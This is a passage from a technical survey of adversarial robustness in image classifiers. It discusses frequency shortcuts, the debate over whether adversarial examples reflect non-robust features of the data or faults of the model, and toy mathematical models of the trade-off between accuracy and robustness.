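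The group estimated that the search would take 354 days on the full ImageNet. A faster method, which tests whole blocks of frequencies and then narrows them down, took about nine. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) used it in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* and found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers trained on all 1,000 classes. For many classes, though, models classified almost no images correctly from the best 5% of frequencies. The shortcuts mostly corresponded to textures. They improved accuracy on shifted test sets that preserve texture and reduced it on sketches and other renditions that don't. A good score on a shifted test set is therefore weak evidence against shortcuts unless someone has checked that the shift removes them.

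### From frequencies to concepts

Filtering experiments can show that certain frequencies are enough to predict a label, or that a trained network depends on them. Jo and Bengio's own figures are hard to reconcile with their broader claim, as it stands, that networks learn surface statistics rather than concepts. With the high frequencies removed, the ordinary 200-layer network still classified 76.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have used information that remained in the filtered images, in which people can also recognise the objects. The 18-point drop in accuracy shows only that the network used other information as well.

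Perfect accuracy on low-pass images would not have shown that a network had the concept either, because low frequencies contain plenty of spurious features, such as the green of a meadow, which remains after blurring. Yin and colleagues found that ImageNet networks trained and tested on images reduced to blobs of colour still classified over 30% of them correctly, although such blobs don't capture the concept of any object.

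Many tasks depend on high-frequency detail. When Wang and colleagues ran an object detector on low-pass filtered photographs in 2019, its score fell from 35.6 to 27.5 on the standard scale of 0 to 100. They note that fine detail may be needed to make out small objects, and that some of the objects the detector missed were unclear to people as well. In current vision-language models, the clearest case is text. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that removing the highest frequencies from a model's internal grid of image information hurt performance most on reading text and charts, and less on general questions about pictures. Letters consist of thin strokes, so a model that ignored them would be unable to read, without being any less superficial.

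Filtering can also reveal abilities that don't show up in ordinary tests. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred test images before giving them to a large image-and-text model. The model's errors became more like people's, with agreement on which images are hard rising from 0.28 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also relied more on shape than on texture. Because the model was not retrained, it must already have been able to classify by coarse shape, but the fine detail in ordinary images had led it to other answers.

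## Training on adversarial examples: features of the data or faults of the model

A filter can only test patterns that someone already suspects, whereas an adversarial attack finds any small change that alters a network's answer. To learn what such changes contain, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) trained new networks on attacked images and tested them on ordinary photographs. The new networks had learned a good deal that was useful for classifying the photographs, which would not have been expected if the changes had only exploited faults in the attacked network. Researchers still disagree about how much of adversarial vulnerability this explains.

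### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for a task with two classes, where the label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. They shift and scale each feature $f$ so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho .$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the data are drawn from. The product $y\cdot f(x)$ is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label, so its average measures how well the feature predicts the label. With this scaling, the average cannot exceed 1.

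A useful feature is also $\gamma$-robustly useful if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

The set $\Delta(x)$ contains the changes that the attacker may make to $x$, usually all those within the perturbation budget. The $\inf$ is the lowest value that any of those changes can produce, so the attacker picks the worst change for each image before the average is taken. A useful, non-robust feature has a $\rho$ clearly above zero but is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma\ge 0$. The attacker can push the feature's average below zero, so that on average it indicates the wrong class.

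In the four-pixel example from the discussion of filters, the feature $f(x)=(x_1-x_2+x_3-x_4)/4$ equals $+1$ for the cow row (11, 9, 11, 9) and $-1$ for the horse row (9, 11, 9, 11). With cows labelled $y=+1$ and horses $y=-1$, its usefulness is 1. An attacker who can change each value by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower $y\cdot f(x)$ by at most $\varepsilon$, so at $\varepsilon=2$ the robust usefulness is $1-2=-1$.

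Suppose the cow pictures also have an average brightness of 150 and the horse pictures an average of 50. The feature (brightness − 100)/50 then has a usefulness of 1 too, but changing every pixel by 2 shifts it by only 0.04, so its robust usefulness is 0.96. Ordinary training doesn't favour brightness over the fine pattern, because the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label. Adversarial training does, because the attacker can reverse the fine pattern. But brightness is a spurious feature, since a cow in dim light is still a cow. Removing the non-robust features therefore doesn't leave only the intended ones, because robust features can also be spurious.

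### A training set restricted to robust features

Nobody can delete a feature from a photograph directly. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to do it indirectly. Let $g(x)$ be the activity in the network's last layer before its answer, which contains all the features that the network uses. For each CIFAR-10 training image $x$ with label $y$, they took another training image at random and changed it in 1,000 small steps to solve

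$$\min_{x_r}\ \lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2 .$$

The new image $x_r$ produces nearly the same activity in the robust network as $x$ does, and it gets the label $y$. Whatever the robust network ignores in $x_r$ comes from the random starting image, so it can't predict $y$. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network. The resulting images still look like the starting photographs, so most of them seem mislabelled to a person.

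They then trained new networks in the ordinary way on each set and tested them on the original test images. The attacks here use a different measure of size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
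| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The first and third networks were trained the same way on different data, yet the third kept about 48% accuracy under attacks that left the first with 4.5%. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps hardly lowered the 48% figure. Ordinary training therefore does not always produce a brittle network, and Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the brittleness is to a large extent a property of the dataset. However, training on the robustified data did not transfer all the robustness. Under attacks at the smaller budget, the third network kept 77% accuracy on its own training images, 62% on new images rebuilt in the same way and 48% on ordinary test images.

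The last row is stranger. A network that learned from pictures with apparently wrong labels classified 87.7% of real photographs correctly.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

A second experiment isolates this effect. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image $x$, chose a target class $t$, and attacked an ordinary network until it answered $t$:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x',t).$$

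They then stored the altered image with the label $t$. On CIFAR-10 the budget was 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, would move each value by about 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. A person would see an ordinary bird with the label "cat".

They chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, the visible object gives no information about the label. With fixed targets, every class gets the label of the next one, so that all the birds become "cats" and all the deer "dogs". The visible object then predicts the label perfectly in training, but the rule it suggests gives wrong answers on real photographs. New networks trained on these sets had the following accuracy on unaltered test images with their true labels:

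| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Both CIFAR-10 results from attacked images are far above chance. Results on Restricted ImageNet are harder to judge because it merges 203 ImageNet classes into nine, and 118 of them are dogs. If each original class supplies equally many test images, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. The relabelled training sets don't favour that answer, but the CIFAR-10 figures are still the safer evidence.

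These results are difficult to explain by overfitting alone. Suppose the attacked network gave weight to a pattern that happened to fit its training images but predicted nothing elsewhere. The attack would use this pattern to move images towards "cat", and a second network would learn it. The pattern would be unrelated to cats in new photographs, so the second network would do no better than guessing. To score 43.7%, it must have learned something from the attacks that also distinguishes the classes in real photographs. The networks also scored 44% (fixed targets) and 55% (random targets) on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set for the same classes, so their accuracy was not merely a result of repeated use of the old test images.

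Ilyas and colleagues ran a second check for fixed targets. They tested the same network on photographs with the shifted labels to measure how far it had learned the visible rule "what looks like a bird is a cat". It agreed with that rule on only 16.2% of images, against 43.7% for the true labels. When they made the training images by attacking a robust network instead, the figures were 65.5% for the visible rule and 5.8% for the true labels. The information in the training images therefore depends on which network the researchers attack. A robust network doesn't use the faint patterns, and attacks on it don't put them into the images.

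The same reasoning could explain why attacks transfer between models. Two networks that learn from the same source are likely to pick up the same faint patterns, and a change that reverses a pattern for one will then reverse it for the other. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images made with a 50-layer network. Attacks on the 50-layer network more often fooled the designs that scored higher on ordinary test images. This is suggestive at best, because only five designs were tested and a general similarity to the attacked network could produce both results.

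### Leaked features and copied ones

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on these experiments, with replies. In one comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) questioned whether the random-target images contain only non-robust information.

The reply gives a numerical example of the possible leak. Suppose a feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and the attack can change it by only 0.1. The feature is robust, since 0.9 still clearly indicates a cat. Random relabelling reduces its correlation with the labels to zero. But the attack then raises the feature by 0.1 in every image labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every image labelled "dog", which creates a correlation of 0.1. A network can learn from this weak correlation and later recognise real cats and dogs, in which the feature appears at full strength.

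Goh measured the leak with ten features from a robust linear classifier, whose robustness he could prove. A linear model restricted to these features and trained on the random-target images reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. He compares this with 88%, but that figure is for restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so leakage could explain more than a third of it, or about a quarter of the part above chance. Goh notes that his estimate is a lower bound, because features from a deep robust network might leak more.

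With fixed targets, Goh found no leak. The same model scored 6.8%, below chance, as one would expect if the robust features pointed to the wrong class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the fixed-target set partly to deal with this problem, and Goh thought it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy there. The 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets is therefore better evidence than the higher 63.3% with random targets.

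Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network might be imitating the first. He showed that a network can also learn from unaltered images with another model's mistaken labels. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the second network can't be copying the first one's parameters, since the experiment works even when the two networks have different designs. They added that if it is copying features, this is what they had claimed, and that it would not generalise unless those features did. In their example, a model associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on its labels would learn the same association and get many real frogs right. The example answers the objection, but a green background is a spurious feature, so the example also shows that we can infer little about concepts from the result.

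### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find changes that carry no information about the classes. He trained ten further networks of the same design, each from a different random start, and looked for a change that minimises

$$L(f,x,t)+\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y).$$

The first term pulls the attacked network $f$ towards the target $t$. The second grows when the other networks $f_i$ stop giving the true label $y$, so the attack has to avoid any pattern that they also use. Nakkiran tested the resulting images on a newly trained network, then repeated the experiment with fixed targets. All figures are for CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255.

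| Measure | Ordinary PGD attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the attacked images: accuracy on true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the attacked images: agreement with shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's attack fooled its target network almost as often as PGD did, but its images hardly ever fooled other networks. A network trained on those images learned only to match their visible content to the wrong labels. So the attacked network had two kinds of weakness for nearly every image, and attackers exploit one or the other depending on how they search.

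Nakkiran also constructed a problem in which, he argued, the data have no non-robust features. Every image is all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule classifies the images perfectly and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. He trained an 18-layer network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then reversed its classification of almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but overfitting later made it brittle, probably because fitting a mislabelled image among nearly identical, correctly labelled ones requires a function that changes very steeply.

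Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that repairing faults in models will therefore not eliminate the problem. They also said Nakkiran's result supported their explanation of why attacks transfer between models, since the attacks that produced no useful training data also did not transfer.

The reply by Engstrom and colleagues is weaker where it argues that networks trained on fixed-target images rely more on the faint patterns than on the visible objects. They cited their own experiment, where accuracy was 43.7% on the true labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones. Nakkiran's run with ordinary PGD gave the opposite result, with 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. His other attack measure gave 33.2% and 27.3% respectively. The attacked images contain usable information in every version,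 but how much a network relies on it rather than on the visible object seems to vary with the settings.

Nakkiran also pointed out a practical consequence. If someone nudged every training image towards the next class but kept the correct label, a network trained on these images should, by the same logic, label 43.7% of ordinary photographs as the previous class, such as cats as birds and dogs as deer. A person checking the training set would find nothing wrong with the images or labels.

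### Trouble with the definition

The formal definition received less support in the exchange than the experiments did. Nakkiran called it vacuous because, for any robust feature, one can define a second feature with the same values on every image the source produces but different values on slightly altered copies of those images. The second feature predicts the label equally well but is non-robust. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features by this definition, so the claim that CIFAR-10 has them is uninformative.

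In a second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh looked for real cases among features that are weighted sums of pixels, $f(x)=a^{\top}x/\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma$. For these the robust usefulness has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert_*}{\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma}.$$

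The first term is the ordinary usefulness. In the second, $\lVert a\rVert_*$ is how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can move the weighted sum, and $\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma$ is how much the sum varies in the data. A feature is fragile if an attacker with a small budget can move it further than it normally varies.

Goh broke the CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs down into their main patterns of variation and measured how useful and how robust each pattern was. The fine patterns were less robust than the coarse ones but also less useful, and no single pattern was both useful and non-robust. He could make a useful but non-robust feature by adding up many weakly useful, non-robust patterns, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

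But he could also make a useful, non-robust feature by mixing a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. Suppose the robust feature predicts the label perfectly and has a weight of 0.6, while the non-robust feature is unrelated to the label and has a weight of 0.8. The mixture has a usefulness of 0.6. An attacker who can move the non-robust part by 1 lowers this by 0.8, to −0.2, so the mixture counts as useful and non-robust even though everything useful in it is robust. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows this, but replied that the fixed-target experiment rules it out as an explanation of their results, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and the new network would then learn the robust part with the wrong label. The claim that useful faint patterns exist therefore rests on the 43.7% accuracy in that experiment rather than on the formulas.

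### Whether other ways of learning use the same patterns

All the networks in these experiments learned from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the faint patterns help networks that learn in other ways. They compared supervised learning with three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to respond alike to two altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove noise. They trained networks with all four methods on images rebuilt from an ordinary or a robust supervised network. Then they fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images.

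On CIFAR-10, the robust images kept a relative usefulness of at least 0.791 under every training method. The non-robust images worked well in supervised learning, but their relative usefulness fell to 0.307 under the least favourable method. Faint patterns from a contrastive network also transferred poorly to other methods. Another contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy by learning from them, but accuracy was only 18.7% under supervised learning and 10.1% under masked modelling. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method and are not "real" features.

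Their measurements are informative, but the conclusion depends on how one defines a real feature. They assume that a truly useful feature, such as people would use, should help under many training methods. But these methods have different objectives. A network trained to fill in missing patches can ignore a pattern that changes each pixel by 2 with very little increase in its loss, however well the pattern predicts the label. Poor results under masked modelling therefore show that this method doesn't learn the pattern, which still correlates with the label. The results do count against a broader reading of Ilyas and colleagues, that any learner can find these faint patterns in the data.

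How well attacks transfer also depends on training. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design stayed the same. The separation is only partial. An attack based on the full contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but one based on a simplified version of the objective lowered it to 33.2%. An attack on the classification loss itself lowered it to 0.8%.

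However, shared non-robust features cannot fully explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers and found that simple PGD attacks transferred more readily among the adversarially trained ones, even across different designs, and only weakly between other pairs. If transfer came mainly from non-robust features, it should be strongest between ordinary networks, which use more of them. Perhaps adversarial training leaves networks with fewer features to choose from, so different networks rely on the same ones.

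### Telling the two kinds apart

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turned Nakkiran's idea into a measurement. For each network under attack they trained four more of the same design from different random starts, and averaged the class probabilities of the four into a joint answer $\tilde f$. For an original image $x$ of class $y$ and an attacked version $x_{\text{adv}}$ with target $t$, they computed

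$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\Vert\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{m_{y,t}} .$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divisor $m_{y,t}$ is the average distance between genuine images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that, for the other four networks, the difference is as large as that between, say, a real dog and a real cat. A value near 0 means that the change affects only the attacked network. Crawford and colleagues call such a change an adversarial bug.

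They checked the measure in two ways. First, new networks trained on images from Nakkiran's kind of attack, which have low values on the measure, again learned nothing useful. Their accuracy was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary attacks. Second, they applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to the images. Images from ordinary attacks kept the false label 95% of the time, while the non-transferable ones kept it only 4% of the time and mostly went back to the true label.

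The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.10. These attacks are the clearest cases of faults in a single network. A dash means that Crawford and colleagues report no figure.

| Budget | Ordinary network: robust accuracy | Ordinary network: share of faults | Adversarially trained: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained: share of faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
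| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

With a very small budget, most successful attacks on the ordinary network exploit faults specific to that network. At 8/255, the budget researchers use most often, practically all of them alter something that the other networks also respond to. The same shift happens in the adversarially trained network, but at budgets about four times as large. These shares describe only the attacks that PGD finds; Nakkiran's attack found faults at 8/255 in nearly every image. The accuracies come from attacks with a prescribed target class, which are easier to withstand, so they are not comparable with those of Mądry and colleagues.

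The two weaknesses also respond to different treatments. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for parameters that can be changed slightly with little increase in the loss. In the experiments of Crawford and colleagues, it reduced the share of faults at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But an attacker could still alter the features that networks share with a change of the same size as before, whereas adversarial training made the required change about four times larger. This suggests that adversarial examples have more than one cause, since a treatment that removed so many of them should otherwise have affected the rest.

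The four extra networks have the same design as the attacked one and learned from the same training images, so they might share faults that come from the design or the images. The measure could then give these faults a high value, making them look like features of the data. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail for some designs and datasets, and that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum. Training the networks on separate halves of the data, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013, would make the test stricter.

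### Why robustified data gives so little protection

The first experiment by Ilyas and colleagues looks weaker now than it did in 2019. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, a more reliable combination of attacks, to test networks trained on robustified data. They measured 12.4% robust accuracy when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255. The result also depended on incidental choices. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images raised robust accuracy from 8.2% to 19.5% under the measure that Ilyas and colleagues used.

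When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the adversarially trained network had 61.6% accuracy under perturbations of size 8/255, while the network trained normally on robustified images had 2.0%. Their accuracy on clean images differed by only three points. At 3/255, the network trained on robustified images had 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for a network trained normally on ordinary images, so the robustified images did give the network some resistance to weak attacks.

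Li and colleagues had taken the gap as a sign that data are not the only source of vulnerability, and that a network with robust features still needs protection against its own faults. If so, attacks on the network trained on robustified images should mostly exploit such faults. But at 8/255, fewer than one in ten successful attacks had a value below 0.10. The rest altered features that the other networks shared, so non-robust features had apparently returned.

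Crawford and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the rebuilding procedure with the network trained on robustified images. The new pictures resembled those from an ordinary network and no longer showed the object that their label named. They explain this by pointing out that a dataset does not determine which features a network will compute from it. Robust features contain non-robust ones. The outline of a horse, for example, consists of many short edges, and a network may learn to rely on faint details of a few of them. This undermines the idea that vulnerability is a property of the dataset and can be permanently removed by cleaning the data. The fixed-target result still stands, because it does not depend on that idea and Crawford and colleagues reproduced it at 33.4%, lower than the original 43.7% but well above chance.

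### What the networks had learned

The relabelled datasets show that a network can fail under attack even though it has learned something general. Ordinary attacks work largely by altering patterns that help to classify photographs the network has never seen. These patterns are therefore not accidents of the training set, though a critic can still call them alien or superficial.

A separate question is how much an ordinary network relies on non-robust features when nobody is attacking it. CIFAR-10 networks reached 85.4% accuracy from images restricted to robust features and 87.7% from images with mainly non-robust ones, so either kind is nearly enough by itself, much as coarse and fine frequencies were. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the standard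 models. Any comparison of two imperfect classifiers would turn up some images like these, so the case for this explanation depends on the paper's evidence that non-robust features cause the errors.

A faint pattern in an image may come from the texture of an animal's fur or from the camera, and the definitions of non-robust features cover both. Even a complete list of the non-robust features in a dataset would therefore not show which of them belong to the objects. The difference matters most where people cannot check by eye. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same definitions to medical images, where an invisible pattern could be an early sign of disease or a trace of the scanner.

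The experiments also weaken the inference that an accurate network has learned human concepts. The fixed-target network was trained only on pictures with labels that a person would reject, yet it classified 43.7% of real photographs correctly. Its correct answers come from a rule that agrees with people's labels on photographs from this source. A normally trained network with a much higher score might be using the same rule, the human concept, or some of both.

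## Mathematical and toy models of brittle learning

The relabelling experiments showed that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict their labels, but not why training makes a network depend on these patterns or whether this dependence is avoidable. Nobody can calculate this for a large network and real photographs, so researchers invent problems small enough to solve. In these problems they know every cue and how reliable it is, and can sometimes prove how a learner will use it. The results hold only under the assumptions that made the problem solvable, and most of those assumptions don't fully hold for real networks.

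### Small changes that add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and answers according to the sign of the total. Changing the image by $\delta$ shifts this score by

$$w\cdot\delta=\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,\delta_i .$$

An attacker who can change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ shifts the score most by moving every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then changes by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$.

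A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If a linear model's weights all have size 0.01, and an attacker changes each value by the usual budget of 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the attacker picked each direction at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical shift would be √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The aligned change is about 55 times as effective, although each value changes by the same amount in both cases. For an image with a million values, the factor would be 1,000.

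Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in 2014, and for a linear classifier their one-step attack is exactly the worst case. The argument explains why adversarial changes do much more harm than random noise of the same strength, and why even a model as simple as logistic regression is vulnerable to them.

It does not explain why 0.96 should be enough to change the answer. Suppose that each pixel differs from neutral by $\mu$ on average, in the direction that favours the right class. The average score of an ordinary image is then 3,072 × 0.01 × $\mu$, and the attack reverses it if $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\mu$, whatever the number of pixels. In Nakkiran's problem with black and white images, every pixel is a strong cue, and a linear rule is very robust. So having many inputs doesn't by itself make a linear classifier brittle. It lets the classifier be accurate using individually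 very weak cues, because their noise averages out, and weak cues are the ones a small change can reverse.

Deep networks are not linear, but most are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. This makes the network linear within small regions of its input space. The distance over which a linear approximation holds varies. Twenty attack steps lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network more than one step did. If the network had been linear across the full range of perturbations allowed, the extra steps would not have helped the attacker.

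### One strong cue and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a problem in which accuracy depends on weak cues. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong cue $x_1$ equals the label with probability $p$, say 0.95, and otherwise has the opposite sign. The other $d$ cues are noisy, with a slight tilt $\eta$ towards the label:

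$$x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

Each weak cue alone is almost useless for prediction, but the average of all $d$ cues has the same tilt $\eta$ and a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt d$. A tilt of $3/\sqrt d$ therefore gives the average the correct sign more than 99% of the time. With 3,072 weak cues, that tilt is about 0.054.

An attacker who can change every cue by $2\eta$, here about 0.108, can move the weak cues' tilt from $\eta$ to $-\eta$. These cues then look exactly like those of the other class, and a classifier that averages them is wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong cue is either $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.108 cannot reverse it.

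Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape the conflict in this problem. If its ordinary error rate is at most $e$, then against this attacker

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,e .$$

With $p=0.95$ the fraction is 19, which gives these limits:

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

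The factor of 19 comes from pairs of examples that no classifier can tell apart. An attacked example of class $+1$ in which the strong cue is right has a strong cue of $+1$ and weak cues typical of class $-1$. An ordinary example of class $-1$ in which the strong cue is wrong looks the same, so a classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong. Examples with a correct strong cue make up 95% of the attacked data, while examples with a wrong one make up 5% of the ordinary data. Each point of ordinary accuracy above 95% therefore lowers robust accuracy by at least 19 points.

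More data does not help, since the bound applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the data distribution. But the training method matters. Tsipras and colleagues showed that, with a slightly larger tilt, ordinary training gives a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, over 99% ordinary accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the strong cue and has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

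Several observations fit this model. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy on real images, and attacks transfer between networks trained on separate data, as they would if the networks all used the same weak cues. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and lowered it when there were many. Perhaps a network with little data can't use the weak cues reliably, so it loses little by ignoring them.

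One objection is that people seem to classify photographs both accurately and robustly, so a classifier that does both must exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle cues that people ignore. That is a reasonable answer for the last few per cent of accuracy. But their toy problem also assumes that there is only one robust cue, that this cue is wrong one time in twenty, and that an adversary can reverse all the other cues at once, which is harder to believe of photographs.

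The strong cue could also be spurious, like brightness in the cow and horse pictures. If the strong cue is the water behind a bird, adversarial training in this problem produces a classifier that ignores the bird entirely.

### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that in very similar problems, ordinary training fails to find a classifier with perfect accuracy and robustness, even though one exists. A small example with invented numbers shows how. One cue equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and 100 faint cues each equal 0.2 times the label, all without noise. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting from zero, gives each cue a weight in proportion to its size. The score is then proportional to 1 + 100 × 0.2², which is 5, and an attacker who can change each cue by up to $\varepsilon$ can reduce it by $\varepsilon$ times 1 + 100 × 0.2, which is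 21$\varepsilon$. Any $\varepsilon$ above 0.24 reverses the answer. A classifier that used only the strong cue would be just as accurate and would withstand changes of up to 1. Ordinary training does not favour it, because both classifiers label every example correctly and the faint cues lower the loss further. Adversarial training with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 would drop the faint cues without reducing accuracy.

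So the trade-off is a property of particular data and not a law. To see where real networks lose accuracy, it helps to split the robust error in two, as Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, did:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right unaltered but would get wrong after some permitted change. Under twenty PGD steps, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust error of 54.2%, made up of 12.7% natural error and 41.5% boundary error, so most of its failures were on images it classified correctly when unaltered. TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, penalises the two errors separately and lets the engineer choose how much weight to give each.

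A shortage of data could account for much of the boundary error. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes that are round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\theta$ and $-\theta$. They set the noise so that a single labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs. The learner uses the example itself as its weights, so each weight is the true value plus noise. When $d$ is large, the noise is larger than the true value. On ordinary inputs the effects of this noise mostly cancel, as the effects of random pixel changes did above. But an attacker can change each coordinate of the input in the direction set by its weight, noise included, so that the effects all add up.

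Averaging over more examples reduces the noise. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, any learning method needs at least $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples to produce a robust classifier. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, $\sqrt d$ is about 55. With enough examples, the conflict in this problem disappears, because a classifier that uses the true centre $\theta$ is both accurate and robust to small changes. The proof also needs only one harmful change per class, so the same change would fool separately trained classifiers.

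Their second problem shows that the number of examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. Every pixel is either $+1$ or $-1$, and linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each pixel to the nearer of the two values does not, because rounding removes small changes. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step made networks almost as robust to moderate attacks as the best then known. Success on MNIST was therefore a poor guide to photographs. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of test images. The network had overfitted in the ordinary sense, even though its accuracy on unaltered test images was good.

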